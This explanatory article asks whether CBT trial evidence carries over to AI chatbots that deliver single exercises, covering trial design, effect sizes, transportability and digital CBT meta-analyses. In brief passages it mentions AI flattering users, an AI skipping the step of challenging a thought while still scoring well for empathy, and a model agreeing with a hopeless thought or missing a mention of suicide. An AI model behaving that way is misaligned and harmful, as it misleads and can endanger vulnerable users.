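# When AI delivers parts of an evidence-based therapy: does the evidence still apply?

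## What a therapy trial tests and what AI systems deliver

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured psychological treatment that teaches people to test their thoughts and change their behaviour. It has done well in many randomised trials, especially for depression and anxiety. A growing number of AI systems offer exercises taken from CBT, and the companies behind them describe the exercises as "evidence-based" or "informed by CBT". Whether the trial results apply to such a system depends on how closely it resembles the treatment that the trials tested.

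### Two exercises from CBT

CBT is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour influence one another, so changing one can change the others. The thought record is a CBT exercise that focuses on thoughts. Britain's National Health Service teaches it as seven prompts in its *Thought record*, and Maynooth University provides a version with a column for each step.

For example, a man messages a friend on Tuesday and has no reply by Thursday. Under "situation" he writes only that he sent a message and got no reply. He records that he feels sad and rates the sadness 80 out of 100. Then he writes down the thought that came to him unprompted, "He's had enough of me," which therapists call an automatic thought. Next he lists the facts that support it (no reply, and the friend left early last time) and the facts against it (the friend took a week to answer in March, and the friend proposed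 meeting next month). He uses the two lists to write a balanced thought: "I don't know why he hasn't replied. He is often slow, and I can ring him at the weekend." He then rates the sadness again, this time at 50.

The evidence columns are for facts, so "he sounded bored with me" doesn't belong there. A balanced thought doesn't have to be cheerful. If a helper gives the man a comforting thought before he has looked at the evidence, the helper skips the step where the man tests his original thought. Therapists call this process cognitive restructuring. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) divide it into identifying the automatic thought, challenging it with Socratic questions (which lead the client to examine the thought himself) and constructing an alternative. They point out that an AI could skip the challenge and still score well for empathy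 and fluency.

Behavioural activation is an exercise that aims to change what people do. Depressed people tend to do less, so they miss activities that might have lifted their mood. Psychology Tools explains in *How To Use Behavioral Activation (BA) To Overcome Depression* that the remedy is to become more active without waiting to feel like it, and that the first step is to record activity and mood.

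Suppose a woman with low mood keeps such a diary for a week and scores her mood out of ten. She gives afternoons in bed a 2 and a phone call with her sister a 5. She then lists things she could do. Using ELFT's *Behavioural activation* (2022), a set of worksheets from an NHS trust in east London, she sorts them into routine, necessary and pleasurable activities and ranks them by difficulty. An activity can be as small as ten minutes of a task or listening to a voicemail. She picks ten minutes of washing-up and a walk with her sister, and puts the walk in her diary for five o'clock on Thursday. At the end of the week she reviews what happened. Her mood rose to 6 with the walk, but she didn't do the washing-up, so next week she plans to wash only the cups. Without this review, the plan would be just a to-do list. "Review and repeat" is the last step in Berkshire Healthcare's *Behavioural activation*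 (2022), a workbook from another NHS trust.

Neither exercise is a course of CBT. Therapists normally deliver them as part of a package, meaning the whole treatment, including its techniques, their order, its length and the support that goes with it. Mind in Bexley's *Depression Group Handbook* (2020), from a local mental health charity in south-east London, describes a fairly small package of six group sessions. In the first, people learn about depression and the CBT model and set goals. The second introduces behavioural activation, and the third reviews how it went and deals with obstacles. Work on thoughts starts only in session four, with a thought diary as homework, and session five covers thought challenging. In the sixth, people review the course and plan how to maintain their progress. Every session but the last is followed by homework.

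A component is one technique from a package, such as the thought challenging in session five. Components and full treatments are not always easy to separate, because some components have become treatments of their own. Behavioural activation, for example, can involve much more than a worksheet. *What is behavioural activation?*, published by TEWV, an NHS trust in the north of England, describes the treatment as usually consisting of weekly one-hour meetings with a clinician for six to twelve weeks.

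### What a randomised trial compares

A randomised trial of a package assigns people by chance to receive either the package or something else, called the comparator. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in severity, age and even characteristics that nobody measured. If one group is better off at the end, the treatment is the likely reason. Before-and-after scores from a single group cannot support that conclusion, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Suhas and colleagues likewise object that when chatbot studies only track symptoms over some weeks, the change may be natural remission.

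Depression trials usually measure symptoms with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine items about the previous two weeks, including low mood, sleep, appetite, concentration and thoughts of self-harm. People answer each item from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 20.

Here is an invented trial. Everyone starts at about 15 points. After eight weeks the CBT group averages 9 and a group on a waiting list averages 12. Scores within each group spread around the average with a standard deviation of 6. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by that spread:

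d = (12 − 9) / 6 = 0.5

Some papers report g, which is nearly the same figure with a correction for small samples. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires, but it hides the original points. A difference of three points on the PHQ-9 is easier to picture than a difference of half a standard deviation.

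If the trial team gives the second group usual care from a family doctor instead of putting it on a waiting list, that group might end at an average of 10.5. The CBT group still averages 9, so the effect size drops to 0.25, although the CBT was the same. An effect size therefore means little without its comparator, and a company that quotes one from a waiting-list trial on its product page has picked a flattering number, knowingly or not.

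The number needed to treat is how many people have to receive a treatment for one more of them to improve by a given amount than would have with the comparator. Suppose 40 in every 100 people in the CBT group halve their PHQ-9 score, compared with 25 in every 100 in the comparison group. The difference is 15 in 100, so the number needed to treat is 1 divided by 0.15, which is about 6.7, or roughly seven people.

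All these figures apply to the package as a whole. Nobody can tell how much of the three-point difference in the invented trial came from the thought records, the behavioural activation or the eight weeks of regular attention. The figures also apply to a particular way of delivering the package. Trial teams write a protocol that sets out what the therapist must and must not do, train the therapists in it, and often have raters score recorded sessions against it.

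### Four ways for a computer to deliver an exercise

Software can present the same thought record in very different ways, and the presentation determines how much of a tested treatment stays the same across users.

| Delivery | What the user meets | Where the words come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed digital programme | Lessons and worksheets on a website or in an app, in a set order | People wrote them before release, and every user gets the same text |
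| Scripted chatbot | A chat in which each answer leads to one of several prepared messages | People wrote them before release, and the software selects among them |
| Language model with a protocol | A free conversation that is supposed to pass through prescribed steps | The model generates them afresh, under the developer's written instructions |
| General assistant | A conversation about anything, in which a technique may turn up | The model generates them afresh, with no protocol for the exercise |

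In a fixed programme, the thought record is a form to fill in. A scripted chatbot presents the same questions one at a time. Researchers tested Woebot, the best-known scripted chatbot, in a randomised trial in 2017, and its maker closed the consumer app in 2025. With both kinds of software, a reviewer can read every sentence a user could see, and a company can sell the exact version that researchers tested.

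A large language model, which generates text from patterns in its training data, removes that possibility. Two users with the same worry get different sentences. The developer can instruct the model to ask for evidence against the thought, but this does not guarantee that the model will ask, or that it will ask before reassuring the user. A general assistant lacks even that instruction. If someone complains to ChatGPT about a friend who has gone silent, the reply may include a question about other possible explanations, depending on how the conversation goes. That question is a fragment of cognitive restructuring, without a rating of the feeling or a list of facts.

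Researchers are increasingly studying chatbots built on language models, which are less predictable than the older rule-based ones. According to a systematic review that Suhas and colleagues cite, these chatbots accounted for 45% of new studies of mental health chatbots by 2024. Half of the studies of rule-based chatbots had tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of the studies of chatbots built on language models.

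### How many people use AI for support, and what they get

In 2025 almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports a similar share in a national survey of 1,009 young people. It puts the figure at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Among American adults, the health policy research group KFF (2026) found that 16% had turned to AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, rising to 28% among those under 30.

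Other estimates vary widely. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports nearly 3% for adolescents surveyed in England. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since RAND's respondents could say yes if they had ever sought advice or help from a chatbot when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", and most adolescents often feel that way. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, collected 19 surveys and arrived at about 27% of AI users, from published estimates ranging from 3% to 70%. The lowest estimate comes from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and is the share of conversations with Claude that were emotional (2.9%), not a share of people. Bodner and colleagues also found that polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the rest averaged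 about 36%. The lower figure looks safer because they warn that bots may fill in a good part of unverified online surveys.

Perhaps very little of this use involves a therapy exercise. The closest category in KFF's poll is advice or coping skills for mental health issues, which 11% of adults reported. Most of the use also takes place on general assistants. In a British poll for the charity Mental Health UK, reported in Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of those who had used chatbots for support named general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, and 29% named products made for mental health. So general assistants, the most common form of delivery, are also the furthest from anything in a CBT trial.

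The systems that researchers build and study are not much closer to the therapies tested in trials. Gaus, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, gathered 132 studies published between June 2017 and July 2025. Suhas and colleagues summarise the review as finding that most applications meant for clients gave non-specific "emotional support" or "counseling" and did not follow a manualised treatment (one with a written protocol). An application that follows no particular treatment cannot be called "evidence-based" on the strength of existing therapy trials.

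In 36 of the studies that Gaus and colleagues reviewed, people used a client-facing application. The median study had 42 participants, 26 of the 36 had no control group, and all but one recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder. Even with a control group, a study of 42 people would miss a true effect of 0.5 about two times in three. User experience was measured in 23 of the studies, and clinical outcomes in only 12. Good user ratings are weak evidence of benefit. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers cautioned that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The two best controlled trials in the review did find reductions in symptoms, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 0.90, but those results apply only to the systems tested in those trials.

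The review's search ended in July 2025, and newer systems may follow treatments more closely. CBT is more prominent in a second review, *Large Language Models Acting as Psychotherapists*, which covers 76 studies. Most of the systems in it either centred on CBT or specified no therapy. The interventions were typically a single session aimed at general well-being, which is at most a component of a treatment like the six sessions in Bexley.

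### A ten-minute thought record

A company might run a well-being assistant built on a language model. The company is the deployer, meaning that it offers the system to users and is responsible for its own claims about the system. A user writes that a friend has not replied for two days and that he feels awful. The assistant offers him a ten-minute thought record, "informed by CBT". If he accepts, the model is supposed to follow written instructions and take him through the situation, the feeling and its strength, the automatic thought, the evidence for and against it, a balanced thought and a second rating of the feeling. No therapist takes part, he has had no earlier session on depression or goals, and he has no obligation to come back.

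The phrase "informed by CBT" accurately describes where the exercise comes from, but a user who has heard that CBT works may well read it as a promise that the exercise will work too. According to GAO, experts similarly caution that such claims can lead people to believe a chatbot offers care comparable to a mental health professional's.

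## The assumptions behind "informed by evidence-based therapy"

Users who take "informed by CBT" as a promise are inferring a product's effect from trials of a different treatment that it resembles. This inference can be sound, but it depends on several assumptions that the trials did not test.

### "It works somewhere" and "it will work for us"

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that a treatment works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish that a treatment works somewhere, but a deployer needs to know that it will work for its own users.

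Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about nutrition and supplied extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with at least half of the fall. Bangladesh copied the programme with little success. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as elsewhere, although the mothers there had learned more about feeding children. The project's food added to children's usual meals in Tamil Nadu, but families in Bangladesh often gave it in place of the child's usual meal, which went to someone else. Also, men in Bangladesh did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law, not the mother, was in charge.

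A thought record can go wrong in the same way. With a therapist, the client does the "examining the evidence" step by listing the evidence for and against a thought. In a chat, the model may write both lists under that name while the user just agrees with them, so the user hasn't examined the evidence.

Cartwright also puts the problem as an equation. For each person, the outcome is

Y = a + bX + W

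where X is the treatment, a is a starting level, W covers other causes, and b is how much the treatment contributes for that person. The size of b depends on what she calls support factors, the other things that must be in place for the treatment to act. A trial measures only the average of b among its own participants. Suppose CBT lowers the PHQ-9 score by five points in people who practise between sessions and does nothing for the rest. If therapists check the homework and 60% practise, the average benefit is three points. If nobody checks and 20% practise, it is one point, although the therapy works in exactly the same way.

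### Seven premises

Cartwright warns that a conclusion is only as secure as its weakest premise. The conclusion that a therapy's evidence still applies to an AI exercise taken from it depends on seven premises.

1. The package beat a comparator. Randomised trials support this best when the comparator was usual care or another treatment. If the advantage appears only against waiting lists, the premise is weak.
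2. The package works without a therapist. The relevant trials are those of unguided digital CBT, meaning CBT by website or app with no human support for the therapeutic content. The premise fails if people benefit only when someone supports them.
3. Users complete enough of it. A deployer can compare its usage logs with how much trial participants did. If most users leave before the evidence columns, the later steps can't help them.
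4. The component works outside the package. Researchers can test this by giving people a single technique, or by adding and removing techniques at random. A technique that helps only after earlier sessions would defeat it.
5. The AI delivers the component as tested, or its departures do not matter. Raters can score transcripts against the protocol. Showing that departures are harmless takes more, namely a comparison of outcomes between strict and loose delivery.
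6. Users and setting are similar enough. Trial results for people of the same age and severity would help. It counts against the premise if the treatment worked less well in a group that is common among the users.
7. The product adds nothing harmful and loses no safeguard. Support would come from systematic records of harm, ideally with a comparison group. One model that agrees with a user's hopeless thought, or misses a mention of suicide, is already evidence against it.

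The table applies these premises to the company's ten-minute thought record.

| Premise | In the assistant's thought record | Evidence the company could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package beat a comparator | The exercise comes from CBT | Many randomised trials, but of whole courses |
| Works without a therapist | No therapist takes part | Trials of unguided programmes, mostly with fixed lessons |
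| Users complete enough | One exercise, with no obligation to return | Its own usage logs |
| Component works alone | No earlier session on depression or goals | Trials of cognitive restructuring by itself |
| AI delivers it as tested | The model has instructions but words each question afresh | None until someone scores transcripts |
| Users and setting similar | A man upset about a silent friend, perhaps with no disorder | Little, unless the company asks users about themselves |
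| No harm added, no safeguard lost | Nobody would notice if he got worse, unless the company built a check | Its own safety tests and incident records |

CBT's reputation is based on the trials in the first row. The company could score transcripts and collect usage logs within weeks, without a trial, but neither would measure whether anyone felt better.

### Adjusting for different users

Statisticians have worked out the premise about users in the most detail. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal effect transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population from experiments in the old one plus observations in the new one. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, then

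P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that researchers assign treatment x, z is an age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New Yorkers, then adds up the weighted results. If the benefit is four points for people under 40 and two points for everyone else, the average benefit in a trial with equal numbers of each is three points. In a city where 20% of people are under 40, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points.

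The calculation is easy, but choosing what to adjust for is harder. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting for language skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result does need correcting. The data on skill look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a "selection diagram", a map of causes with a mark on every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Leaving a mark off assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations, and researchers have to defend that assumption.

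Applying the formula to an AI thought record raises a further difficulty because the same treatment x appears on both sides. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework for studies of medicines, that the standard method assumes there is only one version of the treatment. A therapist's course and a chatbot's exercise are clearly different versions. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their theory can also handle a change of version, but the researcher would have to know how the versions differ and which differences affect the outcome. Reweighting by age and severity can therefore correct for a mismatch in users, but not for the difference between six sessions with a therapist and ten minutes with a model.

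### Comparing the mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this kind of problem in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews and quotes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel starts with "simple induction", which means assuming that a result carries over unless there is a reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. For example, it would be easy to justify applying existing therapy evidence to a new chatbot that nobody has examined.

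The obvious remedy is to check that the AI exercise resembles therapy in every way that affects the outcome, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To be sure of the resemblance, a company might have to measure the outcome in its own users, and then it would no longer need the old trials.

Steel's solution is to compare the two processes only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but, as far as researchers found, not in mice. They could not ethically feed it to people to see which animal humans resemble, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break it down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to its effects on humans.

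The challenge to the automatic thought is the stage of a thought record most likely to differ. A company could read transcripts to see whether users produce the evidence themselves, then ask users how strongly they still believe the original thought. If belief falls about as much as it does with a therapist, the case for transfer is much stronger. But this comparison is less secure than the one with aflatoxin, because researchers still dispute how much of therapy's benefit comes from specific techniques and how much from features most therapies share, such as a good relationship with the therapist.

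### Why there is no generic thought record

In medicine, one product can already rely on another's trials. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States generally doesn't have to repeat the original's clinical trials. According to *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, from the American drug regulator, FDA, it must show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the bloodstream in the same time. Companies can test this by measuring absorption in healthy volunteers. The generic must also match the original in dosage form, strength, route of administration and intended use. An official says in FDA's *Generics-at-a-Glance with Dr. Sarah Ibrahim* that another trial would then be "duplicative".

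The shortcut works for drugs because people know what the active ingredient is and can measure how much of it reaches the blood. If the blood levels match, there is little reason to expect a different result. Therapy has no agreed equivalent of a blood level. Scores for following the protocol measure what the therapist or model did, and completion measures how much the user did, but a regulator couldn't conclude from either that the outcome will be the same. Even with such a measure, a ten-minute exercise would be too small a dose to match the original course of several sessions. Tablets from one factory are also nearly identical, whereas a language model writes a new conversation each time.

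Aarons, Sklar and colleagues (2017), in *"Scaling-out" evidence-based interventions to new populations or new health care delivery systems*, use a better comparison, off-label prescribing. Doctors in the United States may legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition or at a dose it wasn't approved for. The drug may well help, but its approval doesn't guarantee it. A thought record in a well-being app is in a similar position, except that it may also differ from the version tested in therapy, whereas an off-label drug is chemically the same as the approved one.

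### The case for transfer and the case against

The argument for allowing transfer is partly practical. In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) point out that digital tools change faster than researchers can finish trials, so a trial that freezes one version often validates an outdated tool. They propose that trials should test principles, such as the claim that goal setting, monitoring and feedback increase exercise, while developers keep improving the app. The argument is stronger for language models, which companies replace frequently. If every new model needed its own trial, providers might never be able to offer a tested one. Aarons and colleagues add that full trials are slow and expensive, and that the delay burdens groups that researchers seldom include in studies. They argue that a modified treatment can sometimes "borrow strength" from earlier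 trials.

CBT also has an unusually long record of testing, with individuals and groups, in person and online, and in many countries. Cartwright (2011) accepts that many trials in many different populations can support a general claim, provided there is also reason to think the effect is of a kind that carries over. If a treatment keeps working through so many changes, there is some reason to expect it to work after the next one. Writing down evidence for and against a thought is presumably much the same exercise on paper and on a phone.

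However, these replications are mostly of whole packages, and the proposals for borrowing evidence set conditions that are hard for a single exercise to meet. Aarons and colleagues require the adapted treatment to keep its core elements, work by the same mechanism and have enough organisational support. Mohr and colleagues allow developers to change screens and reminders, but usually not to drop a behavioural strategy that is part of the principle under test. They also propose a different kind of trial, which they would require for any product.

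Mohr and colleagues also give the example of an exercise app that uses a sensor to record activity automatically. This makes the app more convenient, but users may lose the chance to notice their own behaviour. Similarly, a model that writes the balanced thought for users is convenient, but they may lose the chance to work it out themselves.

A deployer can find each assumption reasonable even when it's doubtful that all of them hold. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. This is only an illustration, because the real assumptions are not independent and a failure may shrink the benefit without removing it. On balance, the earlier trials make a well-built thought record worth testing and plausibly helpful, but they don't provide an estimate of how much it helps.

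### Degrees of resemblance

The evidence for a treatment applies more to products that keep more of that treatment. The ranking below runs from those that keep the most to those that keep the least.

| Degree of resemblance | Example | What needs new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same protocol, new medium | A website with every session of a tested course | Working without a therapist; completion |
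| Same protocol, generated wording | A model leads users through every session | Also the AI's delivery and new harms |
| Shortened package | Three of six sessions, with the main techniques kept | Also whether the missing parts mattered |
| One component with a protocol | The ten-minute thought record | Nearly everything except the original trials |
| Techniques combined on the spot | A model designs a new exercise for each user | The same, for exercises that vary between users |
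| Mention of a technique | A general assistant asks about other explanations | Everything, since little of the treatment remains |

The order in the middle is debatable because it depends on whether it matters more to keep the tested wording, as a shortened course with fixed text does, or the tested length, as a full course with generated text does. The ranking is based on evidence rather than benefit, so a newly designed exercise could turn out better than the original, but a separate trial would be needed to show that.

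Aarons and colleagues ask for more evidence when more has changed. If only the delivery system is new, they would often accept checks on delivery and reach without measuring health outcomes again. If the population is also new, they would generally want some data on health outcomes. A well-being app that replaces the therapist with a model and the clinic's patients with the general public changes both the delivery system and the population.

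### An "empirically validated" control condition

Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, tested GUIDE, a system that combines techniques on the spot. GUIDE asks a user five questions about a stressful situation and drafts three activities "informed by principles from" CBT. A language model scores the drafts on eight criteria and picks one, which GUIDE then builds from parts such as text boxes, audio and timers. Over 122 sessions, it produced 76 different sequences of parts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not have clinicians formally rate the exercises for fidelity, and list this as a limitation.

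The GUIDE trial randomly assigned 237 students from one computer science course to a single session with GUIDE or with a control programme running on GPT-4.1. In the control, students described their situation, chose "thinking traps" such as expecting the worst, and wrote a more balanced thought with suggestions from the model. Stress, rated from 1 to 5, fell by 0.65 points with GUIDE and 0.35 with the control (d = 0.39). Every group did an exercise, so the study can't show how much of the fall either programme caused. Interpreting GUIDE's advantage therefore requires knowing whether the control itself works.

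Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the control as a "widely used and empirically validated form of CBT support". They point to its use by Mental Health America, a non-profit. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues ran that study on the non-profit's website with an older model, GPT-3 (*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, 2023). Of 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 15,531 completed the outcome survey. The main result on emotions comes from 1,922 of them, who rated the strength of their emotion from 1 to 10 before and after using the tool. Ratings fell for 68%, stayed the same for 25% and rose for 8%.

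The study's randomised trials compared versions of the tool with each other. For example, people who could ask for further suggestions had a 24% greater reduction in negative emotion than people who couldn't. These comparisons are useful for designing the tool, but they don't show that using it is better than waiting ten minutes or filling in a worksheet. People who gave up halfway, perhaps because it wasn't helping, are missing from the results. The validation is therefore evidence only that most people who finished felt somewhat better immediately afterwards.

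It also shows that differences between users matter. Adolescents reported worse outcomes than adults, and simpler, more casual suggestions made the new thoughts more helpful to 13- and 14-year-olds. People who began with strong emotions had larger falls in intensity, which is partly to be expected from high starting scores, but they rated their new thoughts as less helpful.

The 2026 control kept the earlier tool's steps but used a different model, and its users were students earning course credit instead of visitors to a mental health website. Both versions offer ready-made alternatives to the user's thought, but unlike the NHS thought record, neither asks for facts for and against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that 17 GUIDE users received only cognitive restructuring, the same technique as the control group. Their stress fell by 0.88 points, compared with 0.35 in the control group.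 GUIDE selected those 17 people, so the comparison isn't randomised, but if the difference is real, two exercises with the same name and the same underlying model can have quite different effects.

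## How well digital CBT works without a therapist

Unguided digital CBT is the closest well-tested comparison for an AI exercise used alone. Programmes such as MoodGYM and Deprexis deliver a whole course of CBT through a website, though a trial team may still help people log in or send them automatic reminders. Researchers have run randomised trials of these programmes for more than twenty years, mostly in people with depression.

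### Pooling people instead of averages

An ordinary meta-analysis combines the average results published by each trial, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In an individual participant data meta-analysis, researchers ask the original teams for their datasets and analyse each participant's records, still comparing participants only with others in the same trial. They can handle missing questionnaires the same way in every trial and calculate outcomes that the original papers didn't report.

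Researchers with individual records can also see who benefits, by comparing milder and more severe cases within each trial, where everyone had the same comparator. Comparing averages across trials can mislead. Suppose a trial of mildly depressed people finds a benefit of one point over usual care, and a trial of severely depressed people finds a benefit of three points over a waiting list. The larger benefit could be due to the comparator rather than the severity of the depression. Analysing individual records can't repair a badly run trial, and it depends on teams being willing to share their data.

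In *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018) used a dataset of this kind, covering 3,876 adults from 13 of the 16 eligible trials of unguided digital CBT for depression. Their average age was 42, two-thirds were women and about 70% had a job. The programmes had between five and eleven modules. Control groups received usual care, a place on a waiting list, no treatment, or an "attention placebo", which takes up people's time without giving them the therapy.

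The same team had already estimated the average benefit from these data in 2017. They found an effect size of g = 0.27 in favour of the programmes and a number needed to treat of 8. None of the participant or trial characteristics they examined reliably changed the effect.

### What an effect of 0.27 looks like

In these trials, PHQ-9 scores after treatment had a standard deviation of about six points, so an effect of 0.27 equals about 1.6 points (0.27 × 6) on the 0-to-27 scale. If the control group averages 11 after treatment, the programme group averages about 9.4. For comparison, changing one of the nine answers from "nearly every day" to "several days" lowers a person's score by two points.

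The two groups also overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programme user ends up better off than about 61% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. The number needed to treat is rather more encouraging, with one extra person responding for every eight who get the programme.

Whether 1.6 points is worth having depends on the alternative. *Efficacy of Electronic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Alone and Combined With Pharmacotherapy* (Shahtou, Qari and colleagues, 2026), a review of mostly guided programmes, sets five points as the smallest difference on the PHQ-9 that matters, and 1.6 falls well short of that. But the five-point threshold suits one person's change better than a difference between averages, since an average of 1.6 can include some people who gained a lot and many who gained nothing. Karyotaki and colleagues argue that small effects can still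 be useful where mental health care is scarce, and an unguided programme costs very little to give to one more person.

### What a human guide adds

A larger analysis, *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021), compared unguided programmes with guided ones, in which a professional or a trained layperson supports the user with the therapy itself. It included data on 8,107 people from 39 of the 42 eligible trials. The programmes averaged eight sessions over nine weeks.

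Only five of the trials compared guided and unguided programmes directly. A network meta-analysis can also use trials that compared just one of them with something else, such as a waiting list. If guided programmes beat a waiting list by 3.3 points and unguided ones by 2.5, guidance adds about 0.8 points. This works only if the two sets of trials were otherwise similar, for instance in how depressed their participants were. The results after treatment were as follows.

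| Comparison | Advantage in PHQ-9 points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided over waiting list | 3.3 | 2.6 to 3.9 |
| Unguided over waiting list | 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Guided over usual care | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Unguided over usual care | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Guided over unguided | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

In the five direct comparisons alone, the advantage of guidance was 0.6 points, and the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) included zero. The firmer result therefore depends a good deal on the indirect evidence. A randomised trial reported in *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression* also found only a small advantage for guidance (d = 0.15).

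Guidance helped more the more depressed people were at the start, and made little or no difference to those with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9. In the moderately severe group, 55% of those with a guide at least halved their symptoms, compared with 40% of those without one. Karyotaki and colleagues also used their model to predict results for four fictitious patients. For an unemployed single woman of 35 with a score of 25, they predicted that a guide would improve the score by a further 2.2 points. For an employed man of 55 in a relationship, with a score of 10, the predicted gain was 0.2 points, which could easily be no gain at all. The predicted advantage of an unguided programme over usual care was about one point for all four patients. Severely depressed people therefore apparently benefit no less than others from working alone, but gain more from having a guide.

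The advantage of guidance also fades. Six months after the start of the trials, the difference between guided and unguided programmes was 0.1 points, and after a year it was zero. Unguided programmes still outperformed usual care by 1.0 point at six months and 0.6 at a year, though the interval for the one-year estimate extended down to zero. Each follow-up estimate comes from only eight trials.

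Researchers don't always agree on what counts as guidance. A British trial of 691 primary care patients appears as unguided in the 2021 analysis, but Shahtou and colleagues class it as guided because participants received weekly telephone support. Automatic messages may matter too. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for "purely unguided" treatments, which had no reported encouragement from people or software. Their effect on depression was 0.47, compared with 0.72 for all unguided treatments.

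A conversational AI fits neither the guided nor the unguided category. The 2021 definition of guidance requires a person, but a language model can support people by responding to what they write about their thoughts, which a fixed web page can't do. This might provide some of the benefit that a human guide adds. Until trials show that it does, the results for unguided programs are the safer starting point for estimating how well the AI works.

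### How the comparator changes the answer

In the table above, the benefit of unguided CBT depends heavily on what it is compared with. It improves scores by 2.5 points more than a waiting list does, an effect size of roughly 0.4 if the standard deviation is six points. Compared with usual care, the gain is 0.9 points, or about 0.15. The 2017 estimate of 0.27 lies between the two because it combines both kinds of trial, along with a few others.

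Even the finding that unguided programmes beat usual care is fairly recent. An earlier network meta-analysis, based on published averages, found no evidence of an advantage after treatment. Karyotaki and colleagues attribute the change partly to two large trials that the earlier analysis did not include.

Before-and-after scores are even more misleading. In the 2021 data, the average score of people who used unguided programmes fell from 14.2 points to 9.2, which a company could advertise as a fall of more than a third. The average for people who received usual care also fell by more than a third, from 15.2 to 9.8. The two groups come from partly different trials, so the difference between their falls doesn't measure the programme's effect, but the figures show how much people improve without the programme.

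Active controls are the hardest test because, like the treatment, they give people something to do and a reason to expect improvement, but few studies in this literature use them. In *Effectiveness and acceptability of cognitive–behavioural therapy delivery formats for obsessive–compulsive disorder*, unguided self-help beat a waiting list by 0.67, usual care by 0.56 and a psychological placebo by 0.39. Some benefit remains against the placebo, but it is more than a third smaller than the benefit against a waiting list.

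Smartphone apps also had bigger effects when compared with inactive controls than with placebo or usual care, according to The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, a commentary on the largest review of app trials. The commentary suggests a "digital placebo effect", in which people feel better partly because they are using an app at all. A company that tests a chatbot against a waiting list can't separate this effect from the effect of the thought record.

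### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews mostly give larger figures for depression than 0.27, but they include different products and different people.

| Review | What it pooled | Effect on depression after treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrer and colleagues, 2025 | Unguided digital treatments for diagnosed patients | 0.72; against usual care only, 0.38 |
| Butt and colleagues, 2025 | Unguided web programmes, about half of them CBT | 0.37 |
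| Schmitz and colleagues, 2026 | German prescription apps, without guided versions | 0.47 |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2024 | Smartphone apps of all kinds | 0.28 |

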